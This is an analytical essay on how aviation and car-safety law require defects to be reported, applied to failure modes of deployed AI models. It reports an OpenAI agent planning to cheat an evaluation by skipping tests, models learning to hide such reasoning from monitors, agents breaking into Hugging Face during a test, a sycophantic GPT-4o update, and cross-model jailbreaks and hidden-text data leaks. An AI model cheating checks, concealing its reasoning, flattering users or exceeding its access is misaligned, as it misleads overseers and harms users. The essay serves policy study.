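In August 2007, a month before the cracked lug was discovered, FedEx told the FAA about a broken race. Boeing approved the replacement of that bearing as a major repair, but there is no evidence that it knew the old one had broken. So when Boeing's board met to consider whether these failures were dangerous, the FAA had a recent example that the board may not have had. A manufacturer's duty to report cannot fill this kind of gap in its knowledge, because someone else holds the missing information.

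Under the agreement in force in 2007, Boeing could group similar events into one case, and the ten failures led to a single case that covered two of them. Aviation Week reports that similar events would now produce separate cases, which could prompt the FAA to look into the pattern for itself.

That would help with failures that go unnoticed because each one looks isolated, but it would not remove the more basic weakness in section 21.3. The duty works well when a company recognises a danger and would prefer to keep quiet, whereas a company that sincerely but wrongly decides there is no danger will believe it has nothing to report. If it does mention the matter, as Boeing did in 2007, the regulator receives the mistaken reassurance along with the facts.

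### 4,000 reports a year

One remedy would be to require manufacturers to report every broken part of certain kinds, which would leave less to their judgement. The FAA would then have to pick out the dangerous cases itself. Brian Knaup, who manages the FAA branch responsible for safety in service, testified that Boeing already submits about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half of them count as potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 of those lead to ADs.

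| | Number a year | Share of all reports | Share of potential safety issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from Boeing | about 4,000 | 100% | – |
| Potential safety issues | about 2,000 | 50% | 100% |
| Reports leading to an AD | 50 to 100 | 1.25% to 2.5% | 2.5% to 5% |

In a year of 250 working days, this comes to 16 reports a day from one manufacturer, eight of them potential safety issues. If an FAA engineer works 220 days a year and takes one day to assess a potential safety issue, the FAA would need nine engineers for Boeing's reports alone. If each assessment takes a week, it would need about 45, or about 90 if it spent a week on every report. These times are guesses, but properly investigating something like the MD-11 bearing would surely take more than a day. It would also require experts in the FAA's risk method, who were scarce at the agency in 2022.

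Reports that do not lead to an AD are still useful, because the FAA uses them to spot trends across fleets and to establish that some faults are harmless. The more serious problem is that reviewers have limited attention. For each report that leads to an AD, FAA staff receive another 39 to 79 that do not, which makes it natural to rely on the manufacturer's opinion about which ones matter. The 2007 report came with an explanation of why the failure was harmless and did not mention the cracked lug, so a busy reviewer would have had no reason to be suspicious.

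So a regulator gains little from more reports if they contain mainly the manufacturer's conclusions. It needs the observations behind them, such as what broke, what else was damaged and how old the part was, so that someone outside the company might reach a different conclusion.

### When a carmaker "should have determined" that a defect existed

American car-safety law takes another approach and holds the company responsible for the conclusion it should have reached. Under a 1966 law, a carmaker must notify owners and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), if it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect relates to safety. NHTSA sets the deadline at five working days after that decision. Read literally, the law has the same weakness as section 21.3, because a company could avoid the duty by never deciding.

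A federal court in Washington rejected that reading in 1983, in a case against General Motors (GM). It ruled that a carmaker cannot escape its obligations by declining to decide whether a defect affects safety. The trial judge repeated the point in the final judgment in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (Jackson, 1987), writing that the duties to notify and repair arise whether the company "actually determined, or it should have determined" that its vehicles have a safety defect.

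GM nevertheless won the case, which concerned the brakes of about 1.1 million cars that it called X-cars. In 1978, before the cars went on sale, test drivers complained that the rear wheels locked too early under braking, which can make a car spin. GM set up a task force of about 20 engineers, who attributed the problem to single wheels overheating in an unusually harsh test and recommended going ahead with production, with some changes to the brakes. GM introduced the changes gradually and had built nearly 294,000 cars before it began fitting the new brake valve.

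Thousands of drivers later complained of skidding. In a 113-day trial, the government argued that GM had known about the defect from its own tests, or should have known. But the engineering evidence did not support the complaints. In NHTSA's own tests on high-grip asphalt, 35% of the X-cars locked their rear wheels first, compared with 92% of similar cars from the same period. X-cars also had no more accidents than other cars, and an NHTSA official conceded that the agency had no engineering explanation for the complaints. Jackson held that the government had not proved a safety defect, so there was nothing GM should have determined. The appeals court agreed in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (Starr, 1988) that the government had failed to show a defect across the whole class of cars.

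The engineers' worries in GM's internal documents were therefore not enough on their own. Jackson accepted that such documents might have been convincing evidence of what GM knew if the government had first proved the defect. A regulator relying on constructive knowledge must prove both that the defect existed and that the company had enough information to recognise it.

If aviation had the same rule, the MD-11 case would probably depend on the second point. By early 2009 Boeing had received reports of a bent lug, a cracked lug and a deformed pair of lugs, each with a failed bearing. A competent board with these reports would surely have concluded that a broken bearing can damage the lugs. It is less clear whether it would also have concluded that an engine could come off. Boeing could point out that the FAA accepted its reasoning, and officials from both admitted at the hearing that they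 had misunderstood the risk. But that defence is weaker if, as Violette testified, the report of the crack never reached the process the FAA relied on.

Constructive knowledge thus fits cases where a company lost or ignored information better than it fits honest mistakes that other experts would also have made. The MD-11 case seems to involve some of both.

In practice, the rule also can't be applied until the defect has come to light in some other way. According to the Department of Transportation, in 2007 and again in 2010 NHTSA looked at data on airbags that had failed to deploy in certain Chevrolet Cobalts, and both times it decided that it did not have enough data to open a formal investigation. GM had not told NHTSA that the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, which could prevent the airbags from deploying. In February 2014, GM announced a recall that eventually covered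 about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. The 1983 ruling was more than 20 years old when NHTSA first looked at the data, and it had not led GM to report the defect.

A "should have known" standard may usefully influence companies' routines. The law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA* advises carmakers that the five days they have to report a defect run from when they knew or should have known of it, and recommends that they screen warranty claims, customer complaints and field reports. The European aviation rule requires much the same work directly. The advantage of the European approach is that a regulator can check whether a manufacturer is doing this work before anyone has been hurt, without having to prove in court what the manufacturer should have concluded.

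Companies can also protect themselves from blame in hindsight by reporting anything that might later look suspicious. If Boeing therefore filed twice as many reports and the number of dangerous faults stayed the same, the FAA would be looking for the same 50 to 100 cases among 8,000 reports.

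## What may stay secret while operators must act

A manufacturer's report to the FAA can contain design data, test results and calculations that the company would not want competitors to see. Operators need only some of this to comply with an AD, as in the A320 case, and most of the rest can stay private. The FAA also omitted information from its November 2018 AD on the Boeing 737 MAX, and a second MAX crashed four months later.

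### How a private document becomes part of a public order

Many ADs leave the detailed instructions to a service bulletin, which the manufacturer writes and owns. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 Airplanes* (2007) required the operators of 63 aircraft to look for missing or damaged rings and rubber covers in the mechanism that moves the wing flaps. The FAA explained that corrosion and wear could reduce the pilots' control of the aircraft, and it set the inspection interval (2,500 flights) and the deadline for replacing a bad part (400 flights). Operators had to follow an Airbus bulletin for the method of inspection.

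Federal agencies must publish binding rules, so the FAA would normally have to print the bulletin too. It avoids this through incorporation by reference, in which an agency cites a document and the text legally counts as published in the Federal Register. The bulletin is then as binding on operators as the order. In 2026 the FAA made an Airbus Helicopters bulletin compulsory in the same way.

The Director of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation under 1 CFR part 51. According to the FAA, the main conditions are that the incorporation substantially reduces the volume of published material and that the document is available to the extent that fairness and uniformity require. The underlying statute, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), requires the document to be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. Under the FAA's draft manual, the agency must also summarise the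 document when it publishes the order and explain how to obtain it.

If the FAA mentions a bulletin only for information, these conditions don't apply, because operators don't have to follow the bulletin. The agency can also copy the instructions into the order and leave the bulletin out.

### The parts makers' objection

Members of MARPA, the parts makers' association, often compete with the aircraft's manufacturer. In comments on the A310 order, and on a Fokker order published the same day, MARPA argued that laws must be public and so cannot depend on private writings. In MARPA's view, a bulletin loses its private status once the FAA makes it compulsory, and the agency should post it online with the order because a court might otherwise strike the order down.

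MARPA also complained that, in practice, not everyone who needed the bulletins received them. Incorporation by reference saves printing on the assumption that the people affected already have the document. That was reasonable when airlines maintained their own aircraft, since manufacturers generally send bulletins to owners and operators. But by 2007, MARPA said, specialist shops did most of the maintenance, and they and the parts makers needed the bulletins too.

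The FAA agreed that incorporated documents become public information but said they keep their copyright, and it advised people to get copies from the manufacturer. So anyone was entitled to read the Airbus bulletin, but Airbus could still object if somebody reprinted it. The agency was still considering whether to post bulletins online, and it did not change the A310 order.

Five years later, MARPA (2012) told the Office of the Federal Register that binding material should be free online like any other regulation. The office declined to require this when it revised its rules in 2014, but the FAA has since moved towards MARPA's position. Under the draft manual, staff post an incorporated bulletin unredacted in the order's online docket (its public file) and don't need the manufacturer's consent. The manufacturer keeps whatever rights it has against people who copy the bulletin.

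But this applies only once the order is final. While it is still a proposal, staff need the manufacturer's written consent to post the bulletin, so a parts maker may have to comment on instructions it has not seen. MARPA's *Incorporation by Reference*, a page of posts for members, describes how frustrating it is for a parts maker to learn too late that a bulletin cited in an AD disparages its parts. The grievance is commercial, but operators would share it if a bulletin steered them away from cheaper parts that were just as safe.

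Repair shops have had a different problem, because a shop may have an AD and the bulletin it cites and still not know what it must do. An AD may incorporate a bulletin that refers to a manual, which refers to a second manual, although the AD cites only the bulletin. AIN's *ARSA FAA Policy Jeopardizes AD Compliance* (2016) reports the Aeronautical Repair Station Association's complaint that the FAA's legal interpretation left shops to work out for themselves which of these documents were compulsory.

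### What the manufacturer can keep private

Anyone can request federal records under FOIA, but the law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use when it ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that the government can withhold such information without showing that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

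Under the FAA's draft manual, staff similarly keep a manufacturer's proprietary data out of the public docket unless the company consents or the order incorporates the document containing the data. They also leave out the agency's own risk analyses and its review board's papers. The docket must still contain enough to justify the order, and the FAA must preserve any proprietary documents it relied on as part of the official record.

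Manufacturers can therefore usually keep the evidence behind an order secret, but not the instructions that operators must follow. In the A310 case, Airbus could have kept its wear calculations private while the inspection method became public.

In Europe, the instructions reach the people doing the work more directly. According to EASA's *Continuing airworthiness of type design (CAP)* (2024), the agency's internal procedure, the manufacturer must make them available to all known owners and operators of the affected aircraft and, on request, to anyone else who has to comply with the AD. This does not in itself require the manufacturer to publish anything.

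### Orders that go only to those who need them

Regulators would help attackers by describing some faults in public. International aviation rules forbid countries to include sensitive aviation security information in ordinary directives. This includes information that unauthorised people could use to exploit a vulnerability. EASA therefore issues security-sensitive ADs to the national authorities that have affected aircraft on their registers, and those authorities pass them to operators who need to know.

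When EASA issues such an order, it publishes a notice explaining how affected operators can get a copy. Its procedure strongly recommends publishing the order itself once the compliance deadline has passed. One of these notices, EASA (2009), gave the directive's number but not the aircraft type or the fault. Operators who could demonstrate a need for the text could request it from the authority where their aircraft was registered.

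In the United States, section 40119 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to prohibit disclosure of information obtained or developed in ensuring security if disclosure would harm transportation safety or reveal a trade secret. Officials may not use the security label to conceal a violation of law or an administrative error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and the section does not allow them to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress. Congress repealed an earlier version in October 2018, then restored the authority in May 2024 as if the repeal had never happened.

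In 2011 the FAA issued a secret order after confirming with the FBI and the Transportation Security Administration that the chemical oxygen generators in aircraft lavatories created a vulnerability. The FAA's *Lavatory Oxygen Installation Requirements Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2011) describes how the agency first consulted other countries' regulators and four large manufacturers, and briefed the security directors of several unions and trade associations. On 10 February it wrote to the operators individually, giving them 21 days to disable the generators. AVweb's *Secret AD Disables Lavatory Oxygen* reported that the order covered about 6,000 aircraft.

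Airlines finished the work by 4 March, and the FAA published the order four days later. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Various Transport Category Airplanes Equipped With Chemical Oxygen Generators* (2011) still described the danger only as "a hazard that could jeopardize flight safety". Flight crews had received more practical information, because the original notices required airlines to tell the captain that the lavatories had no oxygen, so that the crew would check them after a rapid loss of cabin pressure.

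Disabling the oxygen created a new risk for passengers. In a companion rule, the Federal Register's *Lavatory Oxygen Systems* (2011), the FAA estimated that people on board would need oxygen about once in 100 million flight hours. Assuming a given lavatory was occupied half the time, the risk to a person there was about 5 in a billion per flight hour. The agency judged this smaller than the security risk over the two to four years it would take to restore the systems safely. Outsiders could check the estimate of the oxygen risk but not the estimate of the security risk, which the FAA did not publish.

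Two conditions made the secrecy practical. The FAA knew who the operators were, which matters because an unpublished order binds only those who receive it. The repair was also simple enough that manufacturers did not need to write instructions.

### What the 737 MAX order told pilots

In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The aircraft had a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor gave wrong readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

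The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency AD that gave operators three days to add a warning and a procedure to the flight manual. In the Federal Register version, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the agency estimated that this would take one hour of labour per aircraft and cost $3,825 in total for the 45 on the US register. The order incorporated no manufacturer's document, so its text contained every requirement.

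The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) explained to pilots that one false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. It listed nine possible signs of the problem, such as a control column vibrating on one side only and an autopilot that would not engage. Pilots were to move two switches to cut off the electric motor that adjusts the tail, and leave it off for the rest of the flight. They could then adjust the tail by turning a wheel by hand.

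The FAA did not name MCAS, referring only to a computer command "to improve longitudinal handling characteristics". Most pilots would not have recognised the function because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The agency also omitted that the system could start again five seconds after a pilot stopped using the electric trim switches, although Boeing had included this in its own bulletin the day before. Boeing named MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November.

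The FAA finished its fleet risk estimate on 3 December. According to FlightGlobal, the agency predicted as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of a projected fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody corrected the design. A single crash would have far exceeded the guideline of 3 expected deaths. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency also assumed 99 in 100 crews could follow the new procedure and react correctly within 10 seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

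The estimate of fifteen crashes over decades implied only a small chance of one within months. If every aircraft flew for 30 years, the rate would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 MAXs were then in service, so the chance of a crash in the next four months would have been about 1 in 70. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. A 1-in-70 event can happen, but two crashes in less than five months suggest that the FAA had expected too much of the pilots.

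The missing name probably matters less to the second crash than it first appears, because Boeing had given it to airlines four months earlier. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report indicates that the crew used the cutoff switches but then could not adjust the tail by hand. The flight data suggest that they turned the electric motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the hand wheel that adjusts the tail harder to turn. In its order, the FAA had told pilots that they could adjust the tail by hand after using the switches, and had recommended relieving the forces electrically first, but it had not warned them that the wheel might be too hard to turn at high speed.

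The FAA also did not tell operators what it had assumed about crew reactions, which became public at a congressional hearing in December 2019. An airline or pilots' union that had known about the assumption could have tested the procedure with ordinary crews in a simulator.

The A320 order could work with little detail about the cause because operators removed the faulty software. In the MAX order, the FAA left the faulty software in place and relied on pilots to recognise and counteract it, so the fix depended partly on what pilots knew. In August 2020 the FAA proposed requiring new flight-control software and removing the 2018 wording from the manual.

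### The "AOA Disagree" alert

Boeing had delayed a separate disclosure since 2017. The approved design of the MAX included an "AOA Disagree" alert, meant to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Within months of the first deliveries, Boeing engineers discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. House investigators later found that it did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

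Boeing publicly acknowledged the problem in May 2019. It said a 2017 internal review had concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, so it had planned to restore the alert in a later software update. Boeing did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash, more than a year after its engineers discovered the problem.

The emergency order listed the alert as one of the nine indications and added "if the option is installed". A careful pilot could have worked out from this that an aircraft without the option had no alert, but could not have worked out that the approved design required one.

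When the FAA learned of the missing alert, it also considered the risk low. But Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as one of the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The sensor had already given false readings on the previous flight, but that crew saw no alert to report, so mechanics had one less sign that the sensor was miscalibrated. Boeing had reviewed whether pilots needed the alert to fly safely, but mechanics also needed it to diagnose the sensor.

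### The disclosure duties of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added disclosure duties to section 44704 of Title 49. They apply to companies that hold or seek a type certificate for a transport-category aeroplane, the class that includes airliners. These companies must give the FAA "safety critical information", including:

- how any system that can control the aircraft or change its flight path without a pilot's command works, what it is for and how it can fail
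- any handling problem that breaks the rules unless software corrects it
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects, or has concluded, would have hazardous or catastrophic results
- the safety assessments of these systems.

The company must also disclose any new information, design change or change in analysis that would materially alter what it has submitted. The FAA must ensure that the flight manuals describe any system that acts without a pilot's command and explain what to do if it fails. A company that knowingly violates its disclosure duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

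MCAS fits the first two items in the list almost exactly. Unlike section 21.3, the 2020 law requires the company to explain how such a system can fail even if nothing has gone wrong and the company does not consider the design defective. The word "materially" weakens this requirement, because a company that judged the alert today as Boeing did in 2017 might still decide that it had learned nothing material.

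The FAA gets the full account, and pilots get the part they need in the manual. The law does not require the company to publish any of this.

### Who must know what

An order can work while much of the evidence stays private, provided that each party has what its own task requires.

| Party | Must have | Can do without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | The observations, the ways the system can fail, and the assumptions behind the manufacturer's analysis | Nothing that could change its decision |
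| Operators and their mechanics | Which products the order covers, what to do, the deadline, and every document that contains compulsory instructions | The cause and the design data, if the work removes the fault |
| People who must cope with the fault in use | How to recognise it, what the system will do next, how to respond, and when the response may fail | Design data and calculations that do not affect the response |

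The table omits the public because airlines can complete a repair before anyone else hears of it, as they did in 2011. Publishing an order binds operators the regulator failed to reach and lets outsiders check the regulator's reasoning. There is seldom a good reason to delay publication for an ordinary fault. For a security fault, the regulator can announce that an order exists and publish the text once repairs are complete, leaving out any detail that would still help an attacker.

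The same distinction applies to the deployer of an AI model. If the developer replaces the faulty model, the deployer may need little explanation. But if the deployer's staff have to catch the bad outputs, they need to know what those outputs look like and when their checks are likely to miss them.

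## What counts as a known failure mode in a deployed AI system

An aviation-style duty for AI would have to specify what developers must report. Section 21.3 of the aviation regulations lists events such as fires and brake failures. Such a list is harder to write for an AI model, because people use the same model to write poems, plan holidays and summarise medical records.

A failure mode has to be repeatable, which for an AI model means that the failure recurs at some rate, though not necessarily every time. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can get a good answer today and a dangerous one tomorrow. The conditions under which the failure recurs must be specific enough that somebody else could look for it or avoid it.

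The invented clinic model, which leaves out drug allergies when it summarises long records, helps to separate a failure mode from its neighbours.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure mode | A repeatable way of going wrong under describable conditions | Summaries of records over 200 pages often omit allergies |
| Incident | An event that has happened | A patient has a reaction to a drug after a summary omitted the allergy |
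| Security vulnerability | A weakness that somebody could exploit on purpose | Text hidden in an uploaded record makes the model reveal other patients' data |
| Dangerous capability | Something harmful that the model can do well | The model can write convincing forged prescriptions |
| General limitation | A weakness everyone knows about, with no particular conditions | The model sometimes states falsehoods |

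Some of these overlap. The exposure of patients' data through hidden text is a failure mode, and one of its conditions is an attacker. A dangerous capability, such as forging prescriptions, isn't a failure in itself, since the model does what the user wants, but it becomes part of one if the developer's safeguards against it stop working in certain conditions.

General limitations are harder to separate from failure modes. A regulator would gain nothing from a notice that chatbots sometimes make things up. But if a developer found that its model invents one in five of the doses it gives for children, a notice would give doctors information they don't have and could act on.

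### How researchers define a flaw

Researchers who study the reporting of AI problems often use a broader word, "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that make it possible to violate a written or unwritten policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. It gives "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same meaning, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers tend to use the first word and security specialists the second.

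The word "policy" is the weak point of this definition as the basis for a legal duty. If it means the developer's own policy, a developer could have fewer flaws under the definition by promising less. Including unwritten policies avoids that problem, but then somebody has to decide what they are, and Longpre and colleagues accept that this involves value judgements about how AI should behave. The ambiguity is tolerable in a voluntary form, but a company that faces fines for not reporting would want to know in advance what counts as a flaw.

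The paper compares 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Some accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accept anonymous reports. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the researchers built a web form that accepts flaws of every kind. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. They also answer a question about child sexual abuse material, so that the form can direct those reports to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Later questions depend on these answers, and reporters can send the finished report to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

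Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for technical questions. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form produces more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI carries information in the opposite direction from section 21.3, from outsiders to developers, and doesn't format reports for regulators. A regulator could still use its list of what a useful report contains.

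### What would make a model unsafe

The first finding behind an AD is that an unsafe condition exists. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) *AMC 21.A.3B(b) Unsafe condition*, an aircraft that fails to meet certification requirements generally has an unsafe condition, but an aircraft that meets all of them can have one too. Some events are unsafe only because they happen too often. The CAA's *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* adds that experience in service can disprove assumptions that everyone accepted when the aircraft was approved.

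An AI regulator could use most of the standard for airworthiness directives. It could find a model unsafe without a certified design to compare it with, and it could take frequency into account. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, while an airliner has only one. A tendency to drop details from long documents is dangerous in a clinic but matters little in a tool that shortens novels. A finding about a general-purpose model would therefore have to name a use as well as a behaviour, and the developer may not know about the use.

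Severity also depends on scale. Academics told Longpre and colleagues that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, may look minor for each user and still be severe across society. The FLARE-AI form therefore has separate questions about individual and societal severity. The FAA similarly calculates one figure for the risk to a person on board and another for the risk to the whole fleet. But the FAA can count expected deaths, while there is no agreed unit for measuring slightly worse judgement in millions of people.

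### Which models share the fault

Copies of a model with identical weights have the same faults, but users rarely deal with the weights alone. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and which people use through a website, an API and other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that fixing a flaw properly requires knowing the model, the version, the means of access and the user's location, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

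A new version of a model can gain or lose faults. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply, had a new model answer instead and counted the undesirable responses. When a behaviour's frequency changed substantially between models, these counts predicted the new rate much better than the old rate did. In a similar test on the work of coding agents inside OpenAI, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

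A regulator therefore can't assume that an update has fixed a fault or that it has left the fault in place. Since the developer can retest far more cheaply than anyone else, it makes sense to apply a finding to later versions until the developer shows that the fault is gone.

Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. This might remove the fault, make it worse or leave it unchanged. Part 39 suggests a workable rule, because an AD still applies to an aircraft whose owner has altered the affected part. A customer with a fine-tuned model would likewise have to act on the notice or show that its version doesn't have the fault.

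The comparison with aircraft fails when models from different developers share a weakness. The FAA can order action on an engine used in several types of aircraft because they all contain that engine. If one prompt defeats the safeguards of several companies' models, the models may have no part in common, and no single company can design the fix. They probably share the weakness because they were trained on similar data with similar methods. When one model fails, this similarity is a good reason to test other companies' models, but it doesn't establish that they are unsafe.

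### Rare failures and what testing can reveal

If a model gave a harmful response in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a billion conversations a day would produce 10,000 harmful responses, or about one every nine seconds.

Testers could easily miss this. The chance that a single conversation goes well is 0.99999. If conversations are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is 0.99999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, testers must bring that figure down to 0.05:

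*n* = log(0.05) / log(0.99999) ≈ 299,572

So they need about 300,000 conversations. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many event-free trials are needed to support a claim that the event's rate is below a chosen limit. It warns against treating an observed rate of zero as proof that the true rate is zero.

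| Conversations | Chance of at least one harmful response | Time users take to have that many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 seconds |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.9 seconds |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9 seconds |
| 300,000 | 95% | 26 seconds |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) says a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries. A test of that size would probably find nothing in the invented example.

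But random sampling is an inefficient way to look for rare failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) examine partly written responses and devote more of their samples to those that seem to be heading for the failure. Jones and colleagues forecast failures that have not yet appeared. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model would misbehave, even if it behaves well when asked once. They then take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line relating them to the number of queries, and extend it to the number expected after release. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

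OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations for its simulations, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though a few were much worse. The company doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times daily.

A clean test record can be even harder to interpret when an agent has to complete several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, in which the agent fails all ten tests at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 tries at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that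 conclusion for only 10 tries. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't check.

All this makes it harder to say which failures a developer knows about. A developer that checks its logs still has to find the harmful responses among a billion others. Suppose an automatic monitor catches all 10,000 harmful responses in the invented example but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. Staff would get about a million false alarms a day, and 99 in 100 alerts would be wrong. However, a developer with a sound forecast may know about a failure it has never seen.

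A reasonable definition is that a developer knows of a failure mode once someone there can describe the behaviour and its conditions, and has good evidence that it will recur in use. The evidence might come from tests, users or a forecast. Unread logs would not count, so the definition would need to come with a duty to look for problems, like the one in European aviation law. The developer shouldn't wait for a precise rate. Testers would need about 10 million conversations to see the invented failure 100 times, which would give a fairly firm estimate.

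### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what the company knew. Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. Managers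 had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and released the update.

Early on, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version back first and paying users later on 29 April. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted afterwards that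 the release notes had included too little. It published a short explanation that week and the longer one on 2 May.

On this account, OpenAI did not know of the failure mode when it released the update, because "slightly off" does not identify a behaviour or the conditions that produce it. It knew by 27 April. Under a 24-hour deadline like the one in section 21.3, it would have reported the failure on 28 April, when it was already withdrawing the update and users were complaining publicly. A reporting duty that depended on actual knowledge would therefore have added little, whereas a duty to test for a risk the company was already discussing might have stopped the release.

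In the MD-11 case, news of the cracked lug apparently never reached Boeing's safety process. OpenAI, by its own account, did consider its testers' doubts in its decision but gave them less weight than the user data. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show whether anyone had described the problem more clearly before the release.

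### Prompts that work on many models

Everyone in the field knows that people can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards through prompting, which is called jailbreaking. This general weakness is a limitation. A particular technique that reliably defeats the safeguards of several companies' models is both a vulnerability and a failure mode, since anyone who knows the technique can reproduce the result. The danger depends on what the safeguards were blocking. If the model can provide nothing beyond what is in a school textbook, the main harm is embarrassment to the developer.

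Whether a jailbreak "works" also depends on its success rate. Jones and colleagues found that attempts which seem ineffective can produce harmful answers if repeated often enough. A rate that hardly matters for ordinary users may matter a great deal when an attacker can try thousands of times.

A developer that receives a report of such a technique knows that its own model has the weakness and has reason to suspect that its competitors' models do too. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share these reports with each other, and researchers often had to fill in a separate form for each company. A regulator that received one report could ask the other developers to test for the same weakness.

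### Misbehaviour seen only in training

Developers also see misbehaviour in models they have not released. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. If the developer discards that version, no deployed system has the fault, and the case resembles a defect in an experimental aircraft. But if the developer trains the model further and releases it, the fault may remain.

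Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. After such training, a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating is therefore weak evidence that the cheating has stopped. A developer that thinks it has trained the habit away should still treat the failure mode as known in the released model until it has checked the model's actions as well as its chain of thought.

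"Deployed" has to cover any model that can reach systems outside the company, whether or not it has been released to customers, because OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

### How serious a failure must be

Regulators disagree about how much harm should make a problem reportable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that most official ones, including those in the EU's AI Act and from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), require harm to have happened. Some public databases also accept near misses, and a few laws cover certain events that only raise the risk of harm.

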